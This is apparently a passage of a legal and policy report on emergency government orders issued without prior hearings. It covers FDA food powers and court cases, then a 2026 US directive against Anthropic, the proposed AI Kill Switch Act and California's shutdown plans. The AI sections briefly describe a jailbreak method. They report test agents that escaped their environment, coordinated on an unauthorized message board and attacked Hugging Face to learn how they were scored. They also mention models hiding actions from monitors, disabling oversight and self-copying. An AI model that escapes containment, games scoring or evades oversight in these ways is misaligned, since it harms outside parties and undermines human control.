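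The FDA had invoked its mandatory recall authority only twice before the Las Vegas kratom case. Both companies, the supplement seller USPlabs and a pet food maker, first declined to recall their products but then did so voluntarily, according to HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018). The threat of an order seems to have been enough in those cases.

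### Stopping a whole factory

A food facility must register with the FDA before it can make, process, pack or store food for sale in the United States. If the commissioner suspends its registration, nobody can sell food from that facility, even within the same state. Under U.S. Code § 350d, the commissioner can suspend a registration only if the facility caused a danger in the food, or packed, received or held the food when it knew or had reason to know of the danger.

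Suspending a facility's registration is the most drastic of the FDA's powers over food because it also stops products that may be safe. Justice Peckham criticized Chicago for closing an entire warehouse over one customer's poultry, but Chicago had no law authorizing the closure. Congress has expressly authorized suspension and requires evidence of serious danger connected to the facility itself.

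Commissioner Margaret Hamburg first used the FDA's power to suspend a food facility's registration on 26 November 2012, against Sunland, a peanut butter producer in New Mexico, as Carvajal and Fleder (2012) reported in *In a FSMA First, FDA Suspends a Food Facility’s Registration*. Sunland's peanut butter had been linked to a salmonella outbreak with 41 known cases, later 42, in 20 states. The company's own records showed salmonella in 11 lots of nut butter between June 2009 and September 2012, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Suspends Sunland Inc.'s Food Facility Registration* (2012).

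The FDA also had evidence from its own inspection that autumn, which found salmonella in 28 samples from the plant environment, 13 samples of nut butter and one of raw peanuts, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Suspends Sunland Inc.'s Food Facility Registration*. The law firm pointed out that the suspension gave the FDA the effect of an injunction without the time and trouble of getting one.

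Sunland could ask for an informal hearing, but the dispute ended in a consent decree, which Judge William Johnson entered against the company and its president (Justice Department, *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction Against New Mexico-Based Producer of Peanut Butter*). Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Vacates Suspension Order, Authorizes Sunland Inc. to Restart Operations* (2013) reported that the FDA had restored the company's registration by 7 January 2013. The suspension therefore lasted six weeks at most.

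A court order had replaced the FDA's order, but the FDA still decided when Sunland could restart. The company had to hire an independent expert to write a sanitation plan and get the agency's written permission before it could process or distribute food from its plants, according to CBS News' *Embattled peanut producer Sunland Inc. to reopen New Mexico plant*.

### Do stronger powers come with faster hearings?

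In general, the more the FDA can do alone, the sooner it must offer a hearing. A seizure must go through a court, and the owner may wait years for a trial. The FDA can detain goods on its own for a few weeks, but must decide an appeal within five days. It can stop a factory's sales indefinitely, but must offer a hearing within two business days. The Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* explains that Congress added the informal hearing on recalls to protect companies' due process rights.

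The FDA also needs stronger grounds for its more drastic orders. It can detain food over an unlawful label, but a mandatory recall or a suspension requires a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

But the pattern has several exceptions:

- **Cosmetics.** The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a cosmetic, much as it can with food, but it has 10 days to provide a hearing, according to FindLaw.
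- **Counterfeit drugs.** The FDA can seize these before it files a complaint, but the owner does not get an especially quick hearing within the agency in return.
- **Meat.** Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative detention*, an Agriculture Department representative can detain meat on "reason to believe" that it is unlawful, pending court proceedings. The owner has no equivalent of the FDA's five-day appeal.
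- **Food detention since 2011.** Congress lowered the evidence the FDA needs but kept the same time limits, so the agency gained power without having to offer a faster hearing.

A fast hearing also may not be independent. Only the commissioner can issue or lift a suspension, so a company that wants its registration back must persuade the official who suspended it. In a seizure case, the owner waits much longer, but a judge or jury decides.

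## How urgent must the danger be, and how soon must a hearing follow?

The FDA's hearing deadlines come from statutes, which Congress can change. The Constitution sets a looser minimum. It lets lawmakers decide which kinds of danger allow officials to act before a hearing, much as the Supreme Court held in 1908 and 1950. But some federal appeals courts also expect the official to have had real evidence of an emergency in the particular case. The Constitution requires the later hearing within a reasonable time but doesn't set a number of days.

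### What *Fuentes* and *Mathews* did with the old cases

In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court described summary seizures as exceptions for extraordinary situations. Its examples included misbranded drugs and contaminated food, and it said that all of them had involved a special need for very prompt action. That overstates the urgency of the vitamin seizures, since the trial judges had found no emergency. Neither Peckham nor Douglas had required urgency in the particular case.

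Courts usually decide health cases the same way under the three-part test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) as they did before it, because the public has a strong interest in stopping a danger quickly. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the Court used spoiled food and mislabeled drugs as comparisons when it let a state suspend a driver's license before a hearing.

### Two questions about an emergency

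When an official closes a business without a hearing, the owner usually says there was no emergency. He may mean that the law should not allow action without a hearing against this kind of danger. Or he may accept the law but argue that the official had no good reason to think such a danger existed. A court answers the first objection by reading the law, and the second by looking at what the official knew when he acted.

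How urgent the danger must be and how soon a hearing must follow don't depend on whether the danger turns out to be real. An official can reasonably believe a wall is about to fall and still be wrong, and the later hearing is supposed to correct that mistake.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court considered how urgent the danger must be. A federal statute let inspectors stop work at a mine immediately if they saw a danger to the public. The Court said it had to decide whether the procedure was "incapable of affording due process", not whether an inspector should have issued a particular order. It upheld the procedure while accepting that inspectors would sometimes make mistakes. It also quoted Douglas's "at some stage" rule from the vitamin case.

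The Court added in a footnote that a "pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might make the use of such a procedure unconstitutional. That footnote later became important in the Second Circuit's *Catanzaro v. Weiden* (1999). It is a partial answer to Justice Jackson's complaint that the majority in the 1950 vitamin case had ignored evidence of harassment, and it could have helped Mytinger & Casselberry in that case.

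In the appeals cases below, the owners mostly accepted the law and challenged the official's decision. One reason may be that many cities now write these laws more narrowly than Chicago did. Chicago's ordinance covered all putrid food, even food that could safely be kept until a hearing. Albuquerque's requires an "imminent health hazard" or another "substantial hazard", and Buffalo's requires an "immediate threat" to the public. Under these narrower laws, the city council still decides that officials may act before a hearing, but an official has to judge how urgent each case is.

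### A car crash in Middletown

About 2:30 p.m. on 1 September 1994, a car crashed into a bar in a three-story building in Middletown, New York, and knocked down iron supports at the front. A police officer heard the building creaking, saw the brick wall starting to separate and called for help to get the tenants out. When Alfred Fusco, the city's commissioner of public works, arrived an hour or more later, the facade had cracks an inch wide. A building inspector saw the cracks widening and a beam sagging.

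The public street was five feet away, and power lines ran close to the front wall. Closing the street would also have made it harder to reach a hospital and a firehouse. Fusco and two colleagues decided to demolish the building at once, and work began within two hours of the crash. The next day, city officials and a consulting engineer decided that the building next door also needed immediate repairs or demolition because the shared wall was damaged. The owner, Stephen Catanzaro, said he could not afford the repairs. He signed a form consenting to its demolition but later claimed that the city had coerced him.

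Catanzaro argued that there had been no emergency. His expert, an engineer who had seen only photographs, said that the damaged columns supported just the facade and that workers could have replaced them. The engineer also said that Fusco had never checked the floor joists or calculated whether the building might collapse. Catanzaro also alleged that the mayor wanted to drive poor and minority tenants out of the city and had called the demolition "instant urban renewal."

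The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled for the owners in 1998. It then reheard the case, with a new judge replacing one who had become gravely ill, and ruled for the city in 1999.

The judges assumed that the building had been sound, but held that an official does not violate the Constitution if he has "competent evidence" that lets him reasonably believe there is an emergency, unless his decision is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The visible damage met that standard. The mayor's alleged remark did not help Catanzaro, because Fusco had made the decision and there was no evidence that he shared the mayor's supposed motive.

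The court worried that officials would hesitate to act if every honest mistake could become a constitutional violation. They might even have to hold a hearing on whether there was an emergency to determine whether a prior hearing was required.

That argument is strong for a building that might have fallen into the street that afternoon. It is weaker for the building next door, because the officials had a night to think and an engineer to consult, but the court hardly distinguished between the two. Catanzaro's signature, if he gave it freely, may be the better reason he lost on the second building.

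### Pesticide in an Albuquerque restaurant

On 19 February 2003, a city health inspector, Guy Worthington, found cockroaches in Rick Camuglia's restaurant in Albuquerque. Camuglia promised to deal with them immediately and invited the inspector back the next morning. Worthington returned while an exterminator was spraying a pesticide that can be hazardous to people.

Worthington said the back door was wide open, people were walking in and out, and nobody had covered the food or the tables. The exterminator said the restaurant was empty when he started and he saw no exposed food. He also said the staff knew they had to stay out and wash everything afterwards.

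Worthington checked the warning label and called his supervisor, and they suspended the restaurant's permit. He faxed his report to local media, as the department always did, and reporters arrived that day. The restaurant reopened the next day, after the staff cleaned it and threw out the exposed food.

A state inspector found that the exterminator should have told everyone clearly to stay out for an hour. The inspector detected pesticide on an electric box and a light fixture but did not test the surfaces the staff said they had cleaned. So Worthington had good evidence of careless spraying, but it is much less clear whether any customer would have eaten contaminated food.

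Camuglia conceded that the city's ordinance was constitutional. He argued that it allowed a closure without a prior hearing only for a substantial hazard, that there had been none, and that the city therefore should have heard him first.

In *Camuglia v. City of Albuquerque* (2006), the Tenth Circuit rejected this argument as circular. A hearing is how people find out whether the government is right, so if the government could postpone the hearing only when it was right, nobody would know whether the postponement was lawful until the hearing was over. The judges quoted Peckham's 1908 opinion to show that an owner can dispute an official's finding afterwards. They held that the disagreement about the spraying did not affect whether Camuglia should have had a hearing first.

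That logic is sound for honest mistakes, but Camuglia had suggested that Worthington might have made the mistake on purpose, and the court's reasoning seems to go too far when applied to deliberate errors.

The court examined Worthington's conduct only under a rule, separate from the right to a prior hearing, against government acts that "shock the conscience", which very few bad decisions do. The Second Circuit would have asked whether he had reasonable grounds to see a hazard. Under this court's approach, an inspector who invented a hazard might not violate the right to a prior hearing. The case did not test this, because Worthington had seen the spraying and consulted his supervisor.

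### Mold in Elsmere

The Third Circuit's *Elsmere Park Club v. Elsmere* (2008) concerned a complex of 39 apartment buildings in Delaware, each with a basement apartment that had been empty since a flood in 1989. On Tuesday, 1 October 2002, the town's code inspector smelled mold during a routine visit. He returned on Friday with a state health official, and they found mold, leaks and raw sewage in two sealed basements.

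They consulted the state's chief toxicologist, who thought spores were probably rising into the occupied apartments through pipes and ducts. The town condemned both buildings that day and moved the residents out. By the following Thursday it had condemned every building except the one with the rental office.

The officials took no air samples and apparently never inspected an occupied apartment. The court record did not identify the type of mold, and it contained no evidence that residents had complained of mold or become sick from it. The trial judge therefore found too little evidence of an emergency to justify skipping the prior hearing, but ruled for the town because the owner had abandoned its later appeal.

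The Third Circuit rejected this reasoning, because a later hearing does not make up for the absence of a prior one that the Constitution requires. But the judges still ruled for the town because they thought it had been entitled to act before a hearing. They adopted the "competent evidence" test from *Catanzaro* and held that the mold and the experts' advice satisfied it. The failure to look inside an occupied apartment "particularly troubled" them, but they did not expect a perfect investigation when people's health might be at risk.

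The Third Circuit also rejected an even more deferential approach. The federal appeals courts in Boston and Cincinnati had held that if a valid law lets an official act in an emergency, an owner cannot challenge the official's decision that an emergency existed. The Third Circuit thought this conflicted with the footnote about abuse in *Hodel*.

The town's notices cited the section of its code on buildings unfit to live in, while the lawyers cited the section on emergencies. The court said it did not matter which section applied, since both let the inspector act without a prior hearing. But it still required evidence of an emergency, which is stricter than Peckham's approach.

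The town's case was strong for the basements and fairly weak for the apartments above them. Its officials spent ten days on the complex, so they probably had time to test the air in one apartment or meet the owner for an hour. But if the toxicologist was right, the residents would have kept breathing the spores while the town and the owner argued.

### When the danger can wait

The Second Circuit's *Levin v. City of Buffalo* (2026) shows that an owner can sometimes overcome the deferential test. In September 2019, Buffalo used its emergency powers to demolish a vacant residential building. The city said the building was structurally unsound and drug use there threatened the public. Buffalo had received at least seven complaints about vagrants and drug use since 2015, and someone had died of an overdose on the property in late August.

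But the city waited about a month after the death before demolishing the building, and a hearing about the property was only three weeks away. The commissioner who ordered the demolition testified that he would have waited if he had known about a scheduled hearing. The judges found no evidence that the city had considered anything less drastic, and the evidence about a possible collapse was conflicting. In June 2026 they sent the case back for a trial on whether there had been an emergency.

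The judges applied *Catanzaro* and did not cite the 1908 decision. The main difference from Middletown was time. Fusco had an hour at most and a visibly damaged building, while Buffalo had a month and a hearing date.

On this reasoning, Chicago's officials would have had some trouble justifying destroying the frozen poultry before a hearing. A court would still have to follow the 1908 decision in a case about rotten food, but a city extending it to another danger might have to explain why holding the property was not enough.

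Cities can also weaken their own claims of urgency by waiting to act. In January 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati ruled in a case about a mobile home that a city had declared moldy and beyond saving. The city had given the owner 30 days to submit plans before it would tear the home down, and a wait that long usually leaves time for a hearing. As the title of *The predeprivation hearing required by due process can't just exist on paper* (2025) indicates, the owner needed a real chance to be heard.

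The Sixth Circuit had earlier considered a different kind of danger in *Johnson v. City of Saginaw*. In 2017, a gunfight broke out in front of a Michigan restaurant that its owner had rented out for a birthday party. Later that day, the city cut off the restaurant's water to prevent further events there. The court ruled, over a dissent, that closing the restaurant without a hearing may have violated the owner's rights, according to Overlawyered's *Hearing might be required before city can close business under nuisance-abatement law* (2020).

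### How soon must the later hearing come?

A summary seizure can be much less harsh if the owner gets a hearing before the property is destroyed. The Tenth Circuit described an earlier case in which two foxes at a petting zoo scratched a child. The state required rabies tests for such animals, and a city judge ordered officials to impound the foxes without telling the zoo's owner. The owner got a hearing the next morning, before the city killed the foxes. Chicago could have handled its poultry in much the same way.

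Many laws set a deadline for the hearing. Albuquerque's ordinance entitled a restaurant owner to a hearing within five working days of a written request. Without a deadline, an owner has to argue that the delay itself is unconstitutional.

The main recent authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), about two women who had lent out their cars. Alabama police arrested the drivers on drug charges in February 2019 and seized the cars. The state sued 10 days later to keep one car and 13 days later to keep the other. Both women proved they had not known about the drugs, but one waited 20 months to get her car back and the other about 15.

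They argued that the state should have given them a quick preliminary hearing on whether it could keep the cars until trial. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an owner has a right to a timely forfeiture hearing, meaning one on whether the government can keep the property for good, but not to a separate hearing before it. A court judges whether the hearing is timely by considering:

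- how long the delay was;
- why it happened;
- whether the owner asked for a faster hearing;
- whether the delay harmed the owner's case.

These factors come from a 1983 decision about cash that customs officers had seized, in which the Court accepted an 18-month delay before the government sued. They resemble the test for a criminal defendant's right to a speedy trial.

The third factor counted against both women. According to the opinion on FindLaw, one took six months to answer the state's complaint and another year to argue that she was innocent. The other initially failed to appear. The factor would have counted against Mytinger & Casselberry in a similar way, because its own lawsuit had put most of the seizure cases on hold.

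*Culley* also limits how far owners can rely on Douglas's comparison with criminal charges. Someone arrested without a warrant must normally see a judge within 48 hours, and the two women wanted something similar for their cars. Kavanaugh replied that the judge at that stage considers only probable cause, without a contested hearing, and that the Constitution does not require a fuller preliminary hearing for property than for people. Owners could still argue more narrowly for a quick check by a judge who hears only the government's side.

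Courts may well use the same factors when the government holds food or drugs during a condemnation case. Those factors suit goods that keep, but an 18-month wait would be far too long for fresh poultry. *Culley* is harder to apply to an order that closes a business, because the case concerned personal property that the state wanted to forfeit. The owner of a closed restaurant could reasonably argue that *Mathews* still applies and that each week of closure makes a prompt hearing more important.

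An owner must also use whatever hearing the law offers. In Elsmere, the town code named an appeals board that did not exist, but the town told the owner which board would hear its appeal. The owner agreed to put the appeal on hold and then dropped it. The Third Circuit held that the owner could not challenge a procedure it had never tried, unless the procedure was plainly inadequate.

Five justices expressed doubts in *Culley* about how forfeiture works today. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, said police departments often keep the proceeds, which gives them a reason to seize property and delay its return. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but questioned whether the government may generally take property first and hold the hearing later. He found a long tradition of this in admiralty, customs and tax cases, partly because a ship could leave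 port before a court acted. He was much less sure that the tradition extended to other kinds of property.

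## Has the US government halted an AI model without a hearing, and what powers are proposed?

In June 2026 the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its AI models, and the company switched both off for everybody. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests it got a hearing first. The order relied on export controls, which Congress designed mainly for goods and technology leaving the country. Since then, two members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed powers specifically for AI models, with clearer rules about when officials could act and how a company could object.

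### The order of 12 June

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the company's Claude models. The ban included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying with the directive, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The directive had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export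 controls and tells AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A company with such a check could have kept the models running for Americans. In practice, the directive worked as an emergency halt order, although it was not worded as one. Access returned around 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood the problem to be a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks such as hacking. The government had orally described one such method, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

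Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said the method revealed a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find them without any trick, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had this level of ability. Before the launch, the company, the U.S. government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if finding one was enough to recall a model, companies would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

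These points are reasonable, but they come from one side, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Anthropic had written in its system card, a safety report published three days earlier, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A method that removed those safeguards would therefore be serious, even if this one did very little.

A short hearing might have helped. The two sides disagreed partly about whether other models find the same flaws. A test could probably have settled that in an afternoon, before Anthropic cut off access for what it said were hundreds of millions of people.

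Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the June directive did not meet this standard.

### Could Anthropic have challenged the order?

Anthropic's statement does not name the statute behind the directive. If the Commerce Department used its main export law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Anthropic could not have sought ordinary court review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can normally ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from that review, apart from penalties.

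The company could have appealed inside the department. Export regulations generally allow an appeal to the under secretary in charge of export controls within 45 days, but the decision stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it.

Anthropic could also have asked a court to rule that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. Such claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese textile company because the company had not shown that the department was violating a clear command in the statute. Anthropic might have had a better argument, since people who use a model over the internet don't receive its weights. The department had also previously advised that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export.

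Anthropic's best option might have been a constitutional claim about the lack of a hearing. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same appeals court considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that due process still entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic had received a letter without details and a spoken description of one jailbreak, so it could have argued that it was owed more.

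The government would probably have replied that nobody has a right to foreign trade. The Supreme Court said so in 1904, in a case about officials who had destroyed imported tea because it fell below the government's quality standard. That argument is fairly strong when applied to customers abroad, but weaker when applied to Americans who lost access because of an order about foreigners. The government could say, though, that Anthropic chose to cut those Americans off.

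### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court over a different federal action. Early in 2026 the Defense Department designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label that restricts the use of a company's products in government work. The company had refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation. She found that the government had likely retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had likely denied the company due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another statute while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's needs than to the company's financial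 losses.

Both were early rulings, so neither settled what hearing the government owes. Lin's ruling helps a developer more on notice, but it concerned a label the government put on a company after a long contract dispute. A court might be more patient with officials who believed a model was about to help someone attack a power grid.

In March, the Governor of California (2026) responded to designations of this kind by ordering the state's chief information security officer to review any new ones. If the officer finds a designation improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company.

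### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the federal government an explicit shutdown power. They complained that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover companies that offer others AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely.

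The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. He would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
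- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

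The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary might suspend one account before shutting down a whole model. The company must preserve the model weights and the system's operating records, tell users about the order where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Because the weights are preserved, the company could switch the model back on if the order was a mistake. The Secretary must also report to Congress on each order and the decision behind it.

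Under the text, the power applies only after an incident has occurred, although Lieu's office describes it more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". An official who was sure that a model would help somebody attack a hospital next week could not use the power unless one of the four kinds of incident had already happened.

For that reason the bill may not fit the June dispute, though its sponsors say it addresses that dispute. On Anthropic's account, the government had a demonstration in which a model found some minor software flaws. The model had not killed anyone or resisted a shutdown. The government could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, since the definition of loss of control is very broad. But then almost any successful jailbreak outside a test would be an emergency, even if the model's output was harmless. The duty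 to act proportionately would be the company's main protection.

### How fast would a company get an answer?

Suppose Congress had passed the bill before June, and the Secretary had issued his order to Anthropic at the moment the real directive arrived. The company would have faced these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Secretary issues the order, and it takes effect without a hearing |
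| Sunday 14 June, 5:21 p.m. | Last moment to petition the Secretary to reconsider; the petition does not suspend the order |
| Friday 19 June | If Anthropic petitioned on the last day, the Secretary must decide by now, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Around 1 July | Access returned in the real dispute |
| Tuesday 11 August | Last day to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

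The first two deadlines are roughly as short as the FDA's for food recalls and detentions. But the company has only a weekend to prepare its case, and it might not know what it has to answer, because the bill doesn't require the Secretary to hand over his evidence or meet the company. The Secretary also reviews his own order. If he does nothing for five days, the company loses, whereas the owner of detained food gets it back if the FDA misses its deadline.

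The company has sixty days to file in court. It could file on the first day, because the bill does not require it to petition the Secretary first. But federal courts usually treat an order as not final while the same party is asking the agency to reconsider it, so a court might dismiss the company's case as premature if it did both at once. The company might do better to go straight to court.

The bill sets no deadline for the judges. Appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider it, but the bill does not mention this. Appeals courts also generally rely on the agency's written record and do not hear witnesses. If the Secretary's file contained only the government's account of a jailbreak, the company would have good reason to petition him so that its own test results entered the record.

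The bill also doesn't limit how long an order can last, require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed, or provide compensation for a mistaken shutdown. Oddly, a company would get notice and a hearing before paying a fine of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, but not before the shutdown itself, which could cost it much more.

Another clause could undermine the power altogether. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late report, but it seems to apply to emergency orders too. A company whose off switch failed might therefore have a month to repair it without penalty while the model kept running.

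In late November 2026 the bill was still a proposal. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

Lieu's office also presents the bill as a response to a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Some escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report.

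METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

The attack looks like a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. The agents may also have hidden their actions from monitoring, although using an unauthorized message board is not quite the same as hiding. But all this began in a test, and the bill excludes whatever happens inside "structured testing".

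The government would argue that the test ended once there was a real victim, Hugging Face, whose servers nobody was testing. The definition of red-teaming requires a "controlled environment", and agents that break out are no longer in one.

OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. If a controlled environment is specific to red-teaming, other structured testing presumably doesn't need one. The agents were also still working on the test when they broke in, apparently to find out how it would be scored.

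The government's reading seems better, because Congress would have little reason to protect a company from an order just because its model attacked an outside party during a test rather than during paid work. But a court could disagree, and a company facing a shutdown would ask it to. The version on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. They could fix the problem by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test.

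The bill is also unclear about which models it reaches. It covers a company that earned $500 million in the previous calendar year from "such technology". If that phrase means the particular model, the bill would not reach a model released this year or not yet released, because that model earned nothing last year. If it means large AI systems in general, which makes more sense of the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably covered. But a company must also make "such technology" available to others, so on either reading it is doubtful whether the bill reaches a model that the company uses only internally. That matters because companies test their newest models before they release them.

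Even if the breach counted, an emergency order would not have prevented it. Nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered the company to stop its agents until someone traced the attack to them, and by then the attack had been over for a week. An order could only have stopped the same agents from attacking again.

### California's proposal

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement. After the summer's attacks, he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety laws by 16 November, including a way to shut models down in an emergency, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

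California's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

To issue an emergency order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once and stay in force during judicial review, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it temporarily, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat,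 and lift the order when the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

The state could step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. This might give the developer something like an informal prior hearing, because an official who wants to know whether it will contain a problem more or less has to ask, and the developer can then explain why it thinks there is no problem.

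California's legal test requires a harm that is about to happen, while the federal bill requires an incident that has already happened. The state could therefore act earlier, but it would be acting on a prediction, which is harder for a company to disprove than a claim about a past attack, particularly if the main evidence is how the model behaved in testing. The rule about lifting orders protects the company better than anything in the federal bill, provided that officials will admit that the danger is over.

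Under the report's proposals, developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with the cloud companies that run their models, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The procedures would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent experts would test them periodically to check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report treats a full shutdown as a last resort. It also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be difficult to disable, so the power would work best against companies that keep their weights to themselves.

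Companies now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report proposes cutting the deadline to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk, while the federal bill would also allow 15 days. A 15-day deadline makes little sense alongside an emergency power, because the emergency may well be over before the government learns of it.

The state would also license the auditors who test models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The report suggests the state consider assigning auditors itself. That could matter a great deal in an emergency, because an auditor's findings may be the only technical evidence from outside the company and the government.

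### The California initiative

A proposed state ballot measure, number 2025-034, would create a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. The commission could issue emergency orders "to address imminent catastrophic harm", according to the state's official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026). In limited circumstances, it could also delay a company's plans to make its AI more capable.

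The penalties are much harsher than those in the federal bill. A company could lose up to 20 percent of its California revenue for certain violations, and certain executives could face fines of up to $1 million for each knowing violation. Some willful offenses would carry two to six years in prison. The analysis mentions timelines and conditions for delaying a company's plans but does not describe a hearing on an emergency order. These penalties make an early hearing more important, because an executive who thought an order was mistaken would take a serious risk by disobeying it.

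The state publishes this kind of analysis before supporters can start collecting signatures, so its publication does not mean a measure has reached the ballot. UA.News reported that in November 2026 California still had no power to order the immediate shutdowns that the governor's report proposed.

The report has no legal force. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, Saxena reported. Legislators return on 7 December, which would give them about two weeks. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has also promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), so the idea could survive even if Newsom misses his deadline.

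### Supporters and opponents

Several AI safety and policy groups support the federal bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know somebody can stop it. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a first step and said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

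Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those results are good reasons to require an off switch. But under the bill, an incident in a controlled test could not trigger an emergency order, so the Secretary would have to wait for a model to do the same thing outside a test.

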